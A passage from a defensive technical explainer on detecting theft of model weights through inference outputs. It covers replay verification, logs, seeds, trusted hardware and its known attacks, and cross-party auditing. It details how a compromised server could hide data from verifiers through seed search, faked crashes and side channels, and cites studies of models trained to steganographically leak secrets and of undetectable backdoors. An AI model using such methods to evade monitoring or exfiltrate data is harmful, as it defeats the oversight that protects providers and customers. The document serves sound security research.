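If one machine keeps producing suspicious responses, the provider can isolate it and look for altered code or unusual access. Related alarms on several systems call for a wider investigation into whether the suspicious responses share a user, GPU or software version. Replay also detects software bugs and incorrect settings, so the cause will often be harmless, and an alarm alone does not prove theft.

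The e-process makes it easier for a developer to match its actions to the strength of the evidence. If the calibration is sound, the e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 on honest traffic, and at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. A developer could start replaying more of a server's responses at 20 and isolate the server at 200. Some false alarms are tolerable at 20 because the extra replays take little compute.

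Investigations can also intrude on customers' privacy. To limit this, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms, which the provider computes from user identities with a secret key and changes regularly. Staff would look more closely only when a pseudonym's count passed a set limit. But changing the pseudonyms resets the counts, so a thief who leaks slowly enough could stay below the limit in every period.

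## What must be trusted in logs, seeds and software

The limits and alarms above assume that replay works as intended. An attacker who cannot hide enough data from the verifier can instead try to corrupt the verifier, its records or its random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the inference server, and they set seven conditions for the rest of the system. They also note that replay does not protect against a model designed to leak its weights, which implies an eighth condition, that the reference copy of the model is clean.

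### A verifier that runs the right code

An attacker who controls the verification server can make it accept every response. Only the other filters then limit the leak, which can reach 17.2 bits per token if there are none. None of the three theorems applies, because they all assume a working warden has accepted the responses.

The verifier is easier to protect than the inference server because it does not need to be fast. Rinberg and colleagues suggest simple code that rarely changes, so that people can review every change. It could run on ordinary processors, or in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that lets outsiders check which code it runs. The machine could also stay disconnected from the inference servers except at set times, when it receives new records over a secure channel.

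Another suggestion is to have separate teams run several verification servers in isolated environments. If any one server can trigger an alarm, the attacker has to corrupt them all. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each server, independently of the others. With three servers, the chance of corrupting all of them is 0.1%. But every server holds a copy of the weights, so the chance of reaching at least one copy rises from 10% to 27%. Adding servers therefore makes the check harder to corrupt but exposes the weights more, unless each server can send out very little data.

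Servers that share software can be broken into through the same flaw, and a verifier can also share a flaw with the inference server. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A verifier with the same faulty sampler would probably have made the same mistakes, so the outputs would have matched. Independently written software avoids this problem but rounds numbers differently, so the verifier has to tolerate more mismatches from honest servers, which makes an attacker harder to detect.

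The thresholds need protection as well as the code, so the calibration responses have to come from trusted hardware, as Karvonen and colleagues assume.

### A log of what actually left

Replay checks the log, so it protects the traffic only if the log records what was actually sent. Suppose the seed prescribes "Hello, your parcel will arrive soon", but the server sends "Hi, your parcel will arrive shortly" to leak the bits 101. If the server keeps its own log, it can record the first sentence, and the replay will match. It could also leave the message out of the log, or change the entry before the verifier reads it. No theorem limits how much the server can leak in messages that it logs falsely or not at all.

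The log therefore has to come from a machine that sees the traffic but does not generate the answers. Rinberg and colleagues use the gateway for this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* instead proposes taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of the passing data and send only the hashes to an auditor. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator stores the data and, when the auditor asks for a record, has to produce one that matches the hash.

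Rinberg and colleagues suggest using a *Merkle tree* to protect entries after the gateway has written them. The gateway hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the gateway needs to supply only one neighbouring hash per level. For a billion records, that is 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

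One such ledger would hold the inference records, and another would hold the approved versions of the model. The logging device would sign the hashes with a private key that no other machine has, so an intruder elsewhere could not forge entries. Other systems would keep copies of the hashes they had seen and regularly check that the ledgers still contained them. To rewrite an old entry unnoticed, an attacker would have to break into those systems too.

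These measures show that a record has not changed since the gateway entered it, but not that it was true. Rinberg and colleagues also want the inference server to check the files it loads against the ledgers. A compromised server can skip that check, so the gateway and the verifier have to do it themselves.

The record also has to include the sampling settings, and the server should not be the one to report them. For example, if the server can log any temperature from 0.00 to 2.00 in steps of 0.01, it can generate a response at each of the 201 settings and send the one that encodes part of the stolen data. This can leak up to 7.7 bits per response. The gateway can prevent this by recording the temperature that the customer requested.

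### Checks that the attacker cannot foresee

A developer who replays only a sample of responses must keep the choice of sample secret until the responses have been sent. An attacker who knew which 1% the verifier would replay could hide stolen data in the other 99%, and the verifier would barely reduce how much they could steal. The same applies to an attacker who can influence the choice, for instance by making one server's records less likely to be picked. Replaying every response avoids both problems.

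If the gateway keeps the log and the developer trusts the verifier, a simple solution is for the gateway to fix the record before the verifier draws its sample with private random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues expect that drawing the sample inside a trusted execution environment would almost certainly be enough.

The problem is harder when the party under suspicion produces the records. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking models that run on a network of independent computers, has each computer publish a Merkle root of its intermediate results. Once all the roots are public, a hash of them determines which positions the auditors check. An operator cannot change a computer's results after publishing its root, and should not be able to predict the positions before then. But the last operator to publish may already have seen the other roots, and can then try different versions of the results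 until the hash selects harmless positions.

*Seal, Then Sample* measures how long this kind of search takes when a single prover supplies all the records and their hash determines the sample. With GPT-2, a small early language model, each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds. If a check catches a fraud 99.9% of the time, a cheating prover needs about 1,000 attempts, or about 12.5 seconds, to find a version that escapes it.

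The remedy is to use outside randomness after the prover has committed to its records. The auditor can supply a fresh random number, or both parties can use a public *beacon*, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. The rules must also stop the prover from registering several versions of a record and later picking the one that suits the beacon value, or from choosing which beacon value to use. *Seal, Then Sample* therefore allows one accepted record per request and ties any retry to the original request. A prover can still refuse to answer after seeing an unfavourable sample, so the auditor needs a policy for refusals.

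Two parties who distrust each other can also produce a random number with a coin-flipping protocol. In the one that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses, each party chooses a string of bits and publishes a commitment to it. Both then reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither party can steer the result, because each has to commit before seeing the other's string.

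### A verifier that cannot carry the weights out

The verification server has its own copy of the weights, so an attacker who takes it over has a second way to steal them. The theorems do not cover this route, because they limit only what leaves in the inference server's responses.

The verifier has little to report. Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking all of its output except its decision on each response, which can be a single bit. If it replays a million responses per day, these one-bit decisions total 125 kilobytes a day, and sending out a terabyte would take about 22,000 years.

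| What the verifier sends for each response | Data per day | Time to send 1 TB | Time to send a 72 GB compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 125 KB | 22,000 years | 1,600 years |
| A 16-bit score for each of 500 tokens | 1 GB | 2.7 years | 72 days |

The second row shows why the detailed scores should stay inside the isolated system, although investigators may want them. The monitoring by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues needs three bits per response, because it records seven nested events, which allow only eight outcomes. The program that accumulates the evidence could also run on the verifier and send out only the alarm.

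A verifier's decisions to flag or pass responses can leak a small secret, even at one bit each. If an honest verifier flags 1% of responses, an attacker who keeps to that rate can send about 0.08 bits per decision. A 256-bit key then takes around 3,200 decisions, or less than five minutes at a million decisions per day. The attacker would also need someone who can read the decisions, which normally go only to the security team. The verifier should still not have access to keys it doesn't need.

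### Who may choose the seed

Rinberg and colleagues make statements about seeds that seem contradictory but concern different dangers. A seed from outside and a seed from the server carry information in different directions. In their threat model, they assume as a worst case that outside users can choose the seed. In their appendix, they require that the adversary can neither choose nor influence it, and they recommend that providers not let users set seeds.

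If the accomplice chooses the seed and sends it to the server, the seed itself leaks nothing, because the accomplice does not yet know anything about the stolen data. The server must still answer with one of the responses that the warden accepts for that seed. Theorem 5.1 limits the number of accepted responses for each seed separately and already assumes that the accomplice knows the seed, so the limit holds even if the accomplice picks it.

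If the server picks the seed, it can use that choice to send a message. It has the weights, so it can try seeds until the honest response encodes the next piece of data. Suppose the server and the accomplice have agreed on a random ten-bit label for every possible 20-token opening. The server needs to try about a thousand seeds on average to find an opening with the right label, provided there are enough plausible openings. That means generating around 20,000 tokens, as many as in 40 ordinary responses. The server then finishes the response honestly and reports the seed it used.

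Replaying such a response reveals no mismatch, so even a verifier that reproduces every bit of the computation would accept it. The method takes too much computation to steal a terabyte, but it could leak a 256-bit key in 26 responses. If the provider also returns the seed to the customer, the server can skip the search and write 256 bits of stolen data directly into a 256-bit seed.

Restarts create a milder form of the same problem. If a server may restart a response with a new seed, it can choose among several honest responses. Choosing among *R* attempts lets it leak at most log₂ *R* extra bits per response, or three bits for eight attempts. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want providers to limit and log retries. A provider could also reuse the original seed when it restarts a request.

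Seeds supplied from outside can, however, increase the leak. In the false-alarm example, a 500-token response has ten ambiguous positions on average, each worth one bit, and the warden tolerates 18. About one seed in 150 gives exactly 18. An accomplice who finds such a seed can raise the leak from an average of 10 bits per response to 18, which is still within the limit of Theorem 5.1. The accomplice needs only one such seed, because the same prompt and seed can be sent repeatedly. The direct count of 14.3 bits per response no longer applies because it assumes a random seed, and Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 don't apply because they require an accomplice who does not know the seed.

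The gateway could hash the customer's seed with a secret key before passing it on. Customers could still repeat a request and get the same answer, but nobody outside could calculate in advance which seeds are useful. An accomplice could still find a useful seed by trial and reuse it. It would be safest for the gateway to draw a fresh seed for every request, but this would remove the repeatable answers that some developers use for testing.

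### Three grades of seed protection

After a trusted machine draws the seed, it still matters how much of the resulting randomness the inference server sees, and when. Rinberg and colleagues describe several measures, which fall into three grades.

The basic grade uses a seed that is too long to guess and expands it with a secret key and a secure hash function. This prevents an attacker from preparing a catalogue of useful seeds. The server still gets all the random numbers for a response at once and can explore alternative wordings freely. The basic grade is sufficient for Theorem 5.1 and the direct count.

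In the intermediate grade, which is meant for Theorem 5.3, the random number for each token also depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. The server then has to compute a new hash for every alternative wording, and the developer has to limit how many hashes the server can compute. A trusted machine also expands the seed until it is longer than the response.

Theorem 5.2 requires the strictest grade, in which the key never leaves the trusted machine and the server receives each random number only after committing to the previous token.

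A developer could also keep the random numbers off the server entirely by using an *isolated sampler*. The server sends the scores of the most likely tokens to a trusted machine, which draws the next token and returns it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers a similar exchange for a different purpose, adding noise that hides rounding differences. It estimates that sending about 50 scores and receiving one token takes microseconds, less than 0.02% of the roughly 30 milliseconds a model needs per token. This estimate includes network delay but not the work of coordinating thousands of requests.

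An isolated sampler would hide the seed from the attacker, making the attacker much easier to catch. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention a commit-then-reveal protocol as an alternative. For example, the server could commit to its scores before learning the random number, so it couldn't adjust them afterward to suit the stolen data.

### One answer for each question

The gateway should let a message out only if it answers an incoming request. Without this rule, a compromised server could send text to an accomplice who had made no request. The verifier would then have no prompt to replay, so it could not determine what an honest server would have written. The server could also send several answers to one request, and the limit for a single response would then apply to each answer separately.

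To enforce the rule, the gateway only has to match each answer to an open request. Under the rule, the thief also needs an accomplice who keeps sending requests, and identity checks and per-account limits can be applied to that accomplice.

However, the server can still leak information by pretending that a machine has crashed and cutting off a response at a chosen point. Every token passes the verifier's check, but the length of the response carries a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates the size of this channel from the crash rate in Meta's Llama 3 training. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 hardware failures a day. If responses can be up to 8,000 tokens long, each stopping point carries at most 13 bits, or about 1,200 bits a day in total. This is far too little to steal weights, but enough to leak a 256-bit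 key in about five hours.

Faked software errors could leak more data than faked hardware failures, because software errors may be more common. Suppose a provider sends a billion responses a day and one in 10,000 stops early. If responses are 500 tokens long, each stopping point can encode up to nine bits, for a total of about 110 kilobytes per day. The developer can look for servers that fail unusually often. The gateway could also inject fake failures, which would garble the hidden message, or have another server complete the response with the same seed.

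### No other way out

If the server has a side channel, the limit on the text still holds, but it no longer limits the total amount an attacker can steal. Data could also leave through the timing of messages, which the gateway can partly control, or through radio signals and the power supply. Blocking the last two requires control over the building and its equipment.

Some interfaces return the probabilities of the leading tokens along with the text, which opens a side channel. The last digits of these numbers vary between honest runs, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences. If it accepts any value for the last two decimal digits, each number can carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of hidden data. Twenty numbers per token can then carry about 130 bits, more than a thousand times the 0.1 bits per token that can still be hidden in the text when the verifier checks it by replay. Rinberg and colleagues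 recommend not exposing such numbers. A provider that has to return them could let the verifier compute them, or round them heavily at the gateway.

### A clean copy of the model

An attacker who alters the weights during training can make the model's normal output encode hidden messages with a secret code. The inference server and the verifier both run the altered model, so the replay matches. The theorems still hold, but the output that counts as honest under them contains the hidden message.

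A ledger of approved models helps a verifier detect whether an attacker changed the weights after approval, because the altered file no longer matches its hash. It does not help detect changes made before approval. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a commitment identifies particular weights but does not show that they are the model the provider claims to offer.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot maintain a separate system could use a copy of the software from before the intruder arrived. This works for code, since older software can usually run newer weights. Older weights are less useful as a reference, because a model that has been trained further will give different answers even without an intruder.

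In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained models to leak secrets in this way. Each prompt contained a four-letter secret, and the model hid it in 32 tokens of fluent text, one bit per token. That rate is about ten times the leakage that remains possible under replay. With the best training method for each model, the accomplice recovered the whole secret in 78% of cases for one 8-billion-parameter model and in 19% for a 70-billion-parameter model, which had much less training data.

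These models leaked information from their prompts, not their weights. A language model does not normally read its own weights, so the experiment is better evidence about the danger to customers' data and keys than about the theft of a whole model.

Comparing an altered model's output with the original's is an unreliable test, because harmless training also changes a model's word choices. Westphal and colleagues instead used *linear probes*, simple statistical models, to predict the secret from the models' activations. In the final layer, probes predicted 95% to 100% of the hidden bits in most of the altered models, but only about 60% in the originals. These probes required knowledge of the code. Other probes, which predicted the secret directly without that knowledge, also generally did better on the altered models.

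A developer has the access to activations that this method needs, but to train the probes it must also guess what kind of secret the model might leak. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) found that probes can fail against models trained to avoid them, and that a more constrained set of test prompts restored detection on all five models tested. Rinberg and colleagues also cite a cryptographic result showing that someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. Until detection improves, a developer has to protect the training process as carefully as the servers.

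### The assumptions and the theorems

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | What can support it | Theorems that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier runs its code correctly | It can accept any response | Simple code, isolation, independent verifiers | All three |
| The log is true and unaltered | The verifier replays text that nobody received | Logging at the gateway, Merkle trees, signed hashes, copies of the hashes elsewhere | All three |
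| The attacker cannot foresee or influence the checks | Stolen data leaves in unchecked responses | Fixing records before the draw, private random numbers or a public beacon | All three, unless the verifier replays everything |
| The verifier is not a way out | The weights leave from the verifier | One-bit decisions, no other outgoing data | None, as they cover only the inference server's responses |
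| The randomness is trusted | The choice of seed carries data that replay cannot detect | Fresh seeds from the gateway, limits on retries | 5.1 needs a seed that the server did not choose; 5.2 and 5.3 also need one that the accomplice does not know |
| Every output answers an input | The server sends messages without a prompt to replay | Matching at the gateway, monitoring of failures | All three, for any limit on total traffic |
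| There are no side channels | Data leaves outside the text | Fixed timing and message sizes, no probabilities in responses, physical controls | None covers side channels |
| The reference model is clean | Replay reproduces the hidden data | A ledger of approved models, secure training, tests of activations | All three, for "honest" text to be harmless |

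## What hardware can and cannot vouch for

A developer could run the verifier, or just the program that picks its random sample, inside a trusted execution environment. The developer then relies on the processor's maker instead of on everyone who administers the machine. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that these environments let different parties run a chip, secure it and control the data. In a cloud service, those parties might be Microsoft, Intel and a customer.

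On current servers, the environment is usually a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete operating system that runs in encrypted memory. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor creates a new key for each virtual machine and uses it to encrypt the machine's data before writing it to the memory chips. An administrator can start or stop the virtual machine but sees only encrypted data.

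Encryption doesn't tell an outsider what is running inside. For that, the processor provides *attestation*, which has four steps:

1. The processor hashes the code as it loads. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. A remote party sends a fresh random number, so nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a private key that depends on a secret fixed in the chip.
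4. The remote party checks the signature, checks that the chip's maker has certified the key, and compares the measurement with the expected one.

If an intruder changes one line of the verifier's code so that it accepts every response, the measurement changes too. The developer's other systems can then refuse to send that machine the weights.

### The chain behind a signed report

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces this process on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines the identity key with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, to produce a signing key for its reports. Five certificates connect the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The remote party then compares up to 64 measurements with a list of approved values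 from one NVIDIA service, and asks another whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

A false report can come from any link in this chain. The chip maker, or anyone who stole its root key, could certify a key that has never been inside a chip. The maker could also give the chip a hidden function that no measurement covers.

NVIDIA signs the firmware, and each start-up stage checks the next. But a signature shows only who approved the firmware, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved version might take control while the measurements still look right.

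Key storage is the most sensitive link. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a report with any measurement, on any computer.

The online services could list malicious firmware as approved or fail to announce that a key has leaked. A developer can keep its own copies of the root certificate and the approved measurements, but it still relies on others to report leaked keys.

Some attacks on the chain need only software. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes how to misuse the connections between parts of an AMD processor. The motherboard's firmware configures these connections at start-up, although AMD's security model treats that firmware as untrusted. Malicious firmware can divert what the security processor writes to memory, so the setup appears to succeed even though the protections are not in place. Tom's Hardware reports that one of these attacks, Fabricked,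 lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. An intruder who fully controls a server's software, as Rinberg and colleagues assume, might be able to do the same.

### What a valid report leaves open

Even a genuine report establishes only which code a machine loaded. The verifier has to meet three further conditions.

The verifier's code must also be correct, and attestation doesn't check that. A verifier that assumes far too much rounding noise could accept almost any plausible word and still pass attestation every time. The processor also measures the program only at launch, so the measurement doesn't change if an intruder later exploits a bug in the running program.

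The verifier also has to see the true logs. It could include a hash of its records in the signed report, but this would show only which records it checked, not what customers received. The records arrive through a host machine that may be compromised, so the gateway has to number them as well as sign them. Otherwise, the host could leave some out unnoticed. Confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability, as Gu and colleagues point out, because the host can shut down the machine it hosts at any time. A verifier that stops reporting should therefore trigger an alarm.

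Finally, data must not leave by another route. A report covers only one machine, so it would not show a second server that holds the weights or an unmonitored cable. The protected environment can also have side channels. A research tool called TDXRay traces which parts of its memory a confidential virtual machine uses, without decrypting them. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known behaviour outside the scope of AMD's protections and recommends that software developers guard against them.

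### Confidential computing on GPUs

The H100 was the first widely available GPU with these protections, but they have large gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU but not the GPU's own memory. It also leaves the direct links between GPUs unprotected, which matters because a large model has to run on several GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links.

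In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much these protections slow a server with eight B200 GPUs by running the same workloads with the protections on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, and training lost 10% to 13%. They did not test security. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company.

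The low figure may not apply to a verifier. Asad and Grunseid found throughput losses of 30% to 40% with badly configured software and for workloads with long inputs and short outputs. Replay is the second kind of workload because it processes a finished response in a single pass. A 40% loss would raise the share of the service's computing power needed to replay every response from between 10% and 33% to between 17% and 56%. The increase would hardly matter to a verifier that replays only a sample.

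In 2026, NVIDIA extended the protections to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and calls it the first such system. NVIDIA says the system is in full production.

Encrypting more of the system doesn't make its design easier to inspect. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the H100's system from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages, because most of the components are closed. They found that the GPU encrypts the content of its commands but leaves some of the data used to manage them readable and alterable, so a malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time taken by some memory transfers also reveals their size. With the protections on, they could still read data from 1,042 of the GPU's control registers from the host, and NVIDIA has not documented what most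 of these registers do. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### When someone can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a small device between a memory module and the motherboard. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the device for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such attacks at around $170,000, and many people had thought that only a well-equipped laboratory could afford them.

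The device records encrypted data on its way to and from memory. On these servers, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from the pattern without breaking the encryption. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted weaker encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

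Chuang and colleagues used these patterns to extract the Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign false reports for programs that ran without any protection. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

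The attack also undermined NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. A confidential GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which has to confirm that the GPU belongs to it. With a forged CPU report, the researchers could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, even though that computer was not doing the work. They tested Intel and AMD processors, so the results don't show how well NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs would resist the attack.

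The vendors do not promise to stop such physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that they are out of scope, and has indicated that no software update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD also calls them out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. It took the same position on a different physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But AMD sometimes fixes problems outside its stated scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it offers updates against an attack that requires physical access and could let an intruder run code on the security processor. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's protections cover an attacker who taps the connection between CPU and GPU, but not one who opens the chip package to probe it.

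These exclusions are reasonable if the owner of the data also guards the building. Rinberg and colleagues likewise exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access. But guarding the building is not enough, because a key extracted from any trusted machine can sign reports for another. Attackers could extract a key from a server they own and use it to make a compromised machine in the developer's data centre appear genuine.

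To prevent this, a developer can accept reports only from processors it installed itself. Chuang and colleagues describe this kind of whitelist, and also checks that a machine is in a known, secure data centre. Both measures make attestation depend on guards, locks and an accurate inventory. They offer little protection against an insider who can reach a listed machine.

### Slower, simpler and more varied machines

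A verifier can also do without confidential computing by using an isolated machine in a locked room. That machine doesn't need to be fast, so the developer can switch off features that trade security for speed, and choose chips for their suppliers instead of their performance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how states could check each other's AI projects, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see similar advantages in separate verification hardware, but caution that dedicated security chips have a poor record of their own.

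Another option is to use machines from different suppliers. A hidden function in one company's GPUs might make a dishonest response pass, but another company's chips probably wouldn't contain the same function. Different chips round numbers differently, so their results won't match exactly, but making the wrong word pass usually requires a much larger distortion than rounding causes. In the first weather example, "mild" lost to "cold" by 1.35 points, while a typical rounding difference might be 0.02. A change large enough to make "mild" win would be easy to detect with a second machine. A hidden function could still decide near-ties, but the warden already tolerates that much leakage.

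Baker and colleagues suggest the same kind of comparison for a verifier that has to use chips it doesn't trust. The verifier could have the code converted for its own hardware, which would force any hidden behaviour in the suspect chips to stay close to normal. However, chips from different brands may still share a supply chain, as the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both NVIDIA and AMD.

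Recomputation on ordinary processors avoids GPUs, but it is slow. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as much computing power as running it. At that rate, checking one response in 10,000 would take as much computing power as the whole service. Cankaya's emulator imitates only a GPU's arithmetic and should need much less. It would take an estimated thirty or more server processors to handle 3,200 sequences a day.

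That is a tiny sample of a billion daily responses, but it would be enough to check on a faster GPU verifier. Suppose the GPU verifier has a hidden flaw that makes it accept anything from the attacker, so that each dishonest 500-token response carries the full 17.2 bits per token:

| Share of dishonest responses | Stolen data per day | Time to send a terabyte | Dishonest responses in the slow sample |
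|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8 GB | 93 days | 32 per day |
| 0.1% | 1.08 GB | 2.5 years | 3 per day |
| 0.01% | 108 MB | 25 years | 1 every 3 days |

The slow machine would find the theft long before it finished, and responses this full of hidden data would be easy to recognise.

### Chips altered before delivery

All of these arrangements need at least one chip that computes correctly. Attestation cannot show that a chip does so, because an altered chip can still hold a genuine key and sign a valid report about its software.

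A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that the risk is greatest during design and manufacture. A Trojan could be very small. For example, one that made a processor's random numbers predictable would let an attacker work out which responses the verifier would replay, without changing the verifier's code.

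Inspecting a chip may not reveal that it has been altered. Schneier (2018), in *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, discusses research on Trojans that alter only the *dopants*, impurities added to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Changing the dopants can disable or alter a transistor while the wiring looks the same. The researchers noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice, so their work shows only that such attacks are possible.

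*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers defences from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique provides enough protection. According to the summary in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a highly capable adversary could hide malicious functions in circuit designs bought from another company, change the dopants, or swap pieces of silicon during packaging. A software update cannot repair any of these changes.

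Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also propose neutral organisations to carry out checks, and ways for manufacturers to share evidence without revealing trade secrets. A verifier would be a good candidate for the strictest checks because it needs far fewer chips than the service it verifies.

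Even a laboratory that cuts chips open can miss a Trojan if it inspects only a sample. Suppose a developer buys 100 processors and has a laboratory cut open ten, chosen at random. If half of the 100 contain a Trojan that the laboratory can recognise, it will almost certainly find one, but if only one chip is altered, it has a 10% chance of picking that chip. The developer can make such a targeted attack harder by choosing the verifier's processor at random after delivery, so that a supplier cannot know which chip to alter.

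## When the provider itself is not trusted

So far, the provider has controlled everything except the compromised server. It keeps the logs, draws the seeds, owns the verifier and guards the building. Customers and governments may want to check the provider's computations too, and they have little reason to rely on records and machines that the provider controls.

### Who checks whom

Rinberg and colleagues describe a provider that guards against an intruder. The inference server is the prover, and the provider's own replay machine is the verifier. The provider trusts this machine, so it can give the machine the weights and let it read every prompt.

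A customer who wants to check a provider is in a weaker position. The provider, now the prover, has no need to smuggle out weights it already owns, but it can save money by serving something cheaper than it advertises. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including smaller models, weights rounded to fewer bits, skipped layers, shortened conversations and cached answers. The customer knows the prompt it sent and the answer it received, but replay also requires the weights, the seed and any hidden instructions the provider adds to the prompt. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have these.

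A trusted execution environment can give the customer's program access to the weights without revealing them to the customer. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the program runs inside such an environment, recomputes parts of the model's work and compares the results with hashes and values that the provider recorded earlier. The customer must then trust the attestation, and therefore the chip's maker.

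In a third arrangement, a state or its auditor checks a rival's data centre under an agreement on AI. The data centre's operator is the prover and may be running undeclared work, such as training a forbidden model. The leaked data could then be the results of that work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* treats both sides as hostile states and argues that checking only totals, such as the amount of computation used for training, would not stop covert development.

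An untrusted provider is the hardest case because it can write the prompts, read the answers, staff the building and choose the chips. It also has reason to fear the verifier, since an inspection gives the verifier a good opportunity to steal weights or customers' data.

| Arrangement | Prover | Verifier | What the check should reveal or prevent | Earlier assumptions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
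| Provider against intruder | Inference server | Provider's replay machine | Theft of weights through answers | None, if the rest of the provider's system is sound |
| Customer against provider | Provider | Customer | A cheaper model or altered settings | The verifier has the weights and the full prompt, and a trusted party draws the seed and supplies the reference model |
| State against rival | Operator of the data centre | Rival state or its auditor | Export of results from undeclared work | As above, and also honest logs, a guarded building and a verifier that keeps secrets |

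### A gateway without a jointly trusted chip

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, proposes a device for the third arrangement. The device combines the traffic taps described earlier, which send the verifier only hashes, with measures against hidden signals.

Each network packet has a *header* with delivery information and a *payload* with the content. Hashing the payload lets the verifier check it later. The header is harder to check because some of its fields can take almost any value. For example, when a computer opens a connection, it picks a *port number* to identify the connection. A data centre that fetches files from outside can pick from about 28,000 port numbers, so each new connection can carry almost 15 hidden bits.

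The device therefore includes an *active warden*. The warden in the prisoners' problem reads letters and decides whether to pass them on, but an active warden also rewrites them. It works like the reverse firewalls described earlier, by replacing the parts of a message that have many equivalent forms. A packet passes through these steps:

1. The warden sets unused padding to zero and overwrites the free header fields with random values. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right connection.
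2. The device holds the packet and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in its timing.
3. A processor hashes the payloads, usually several packets at a time, and sends only the hashes to the verifier over a separate fibre.

In the first step, fixed values would be easier to check than random ones, but predictable header fields would let outsiders hijack connections. If either side chose the random values alone, it could encode messages in them. The two sides therefore generate them with the coin-flipping protocol described earlier. They do this in bulk beforehand and use the values in a fixed order, so packets don't have to wait.

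Each side also has to know that the device follows these rules. Earlier active wardens relied on one party that everyone trusted. In this design, no processor needs the trust of both sides, because the side that distrusts it can watch its output through a passive optical splitter, a simple component that divides the light in a fibre between two paths. The operator uses a splitter to check that the verifier receives the correct hashes and nothing else. The hash processor might still signal to the verifier through the timing of its messages, so the hashes pass through a second timing stage, which the operator controls. The verifier uses its own splitter after that stage to check whether the operator altered anything.

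To see how a later check works, suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks this hash, the operator has to send both prompts and both answers to a checking facility, which repeats the computation, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them again.

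A matching hash shows that declared work can account for those packets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues argue that after many such checks, the verifier can be confident that the cluster had no time left for hidden work. To conclude this, the verifier must know how many chips the operator has, and their design does not cover undeclared chips.

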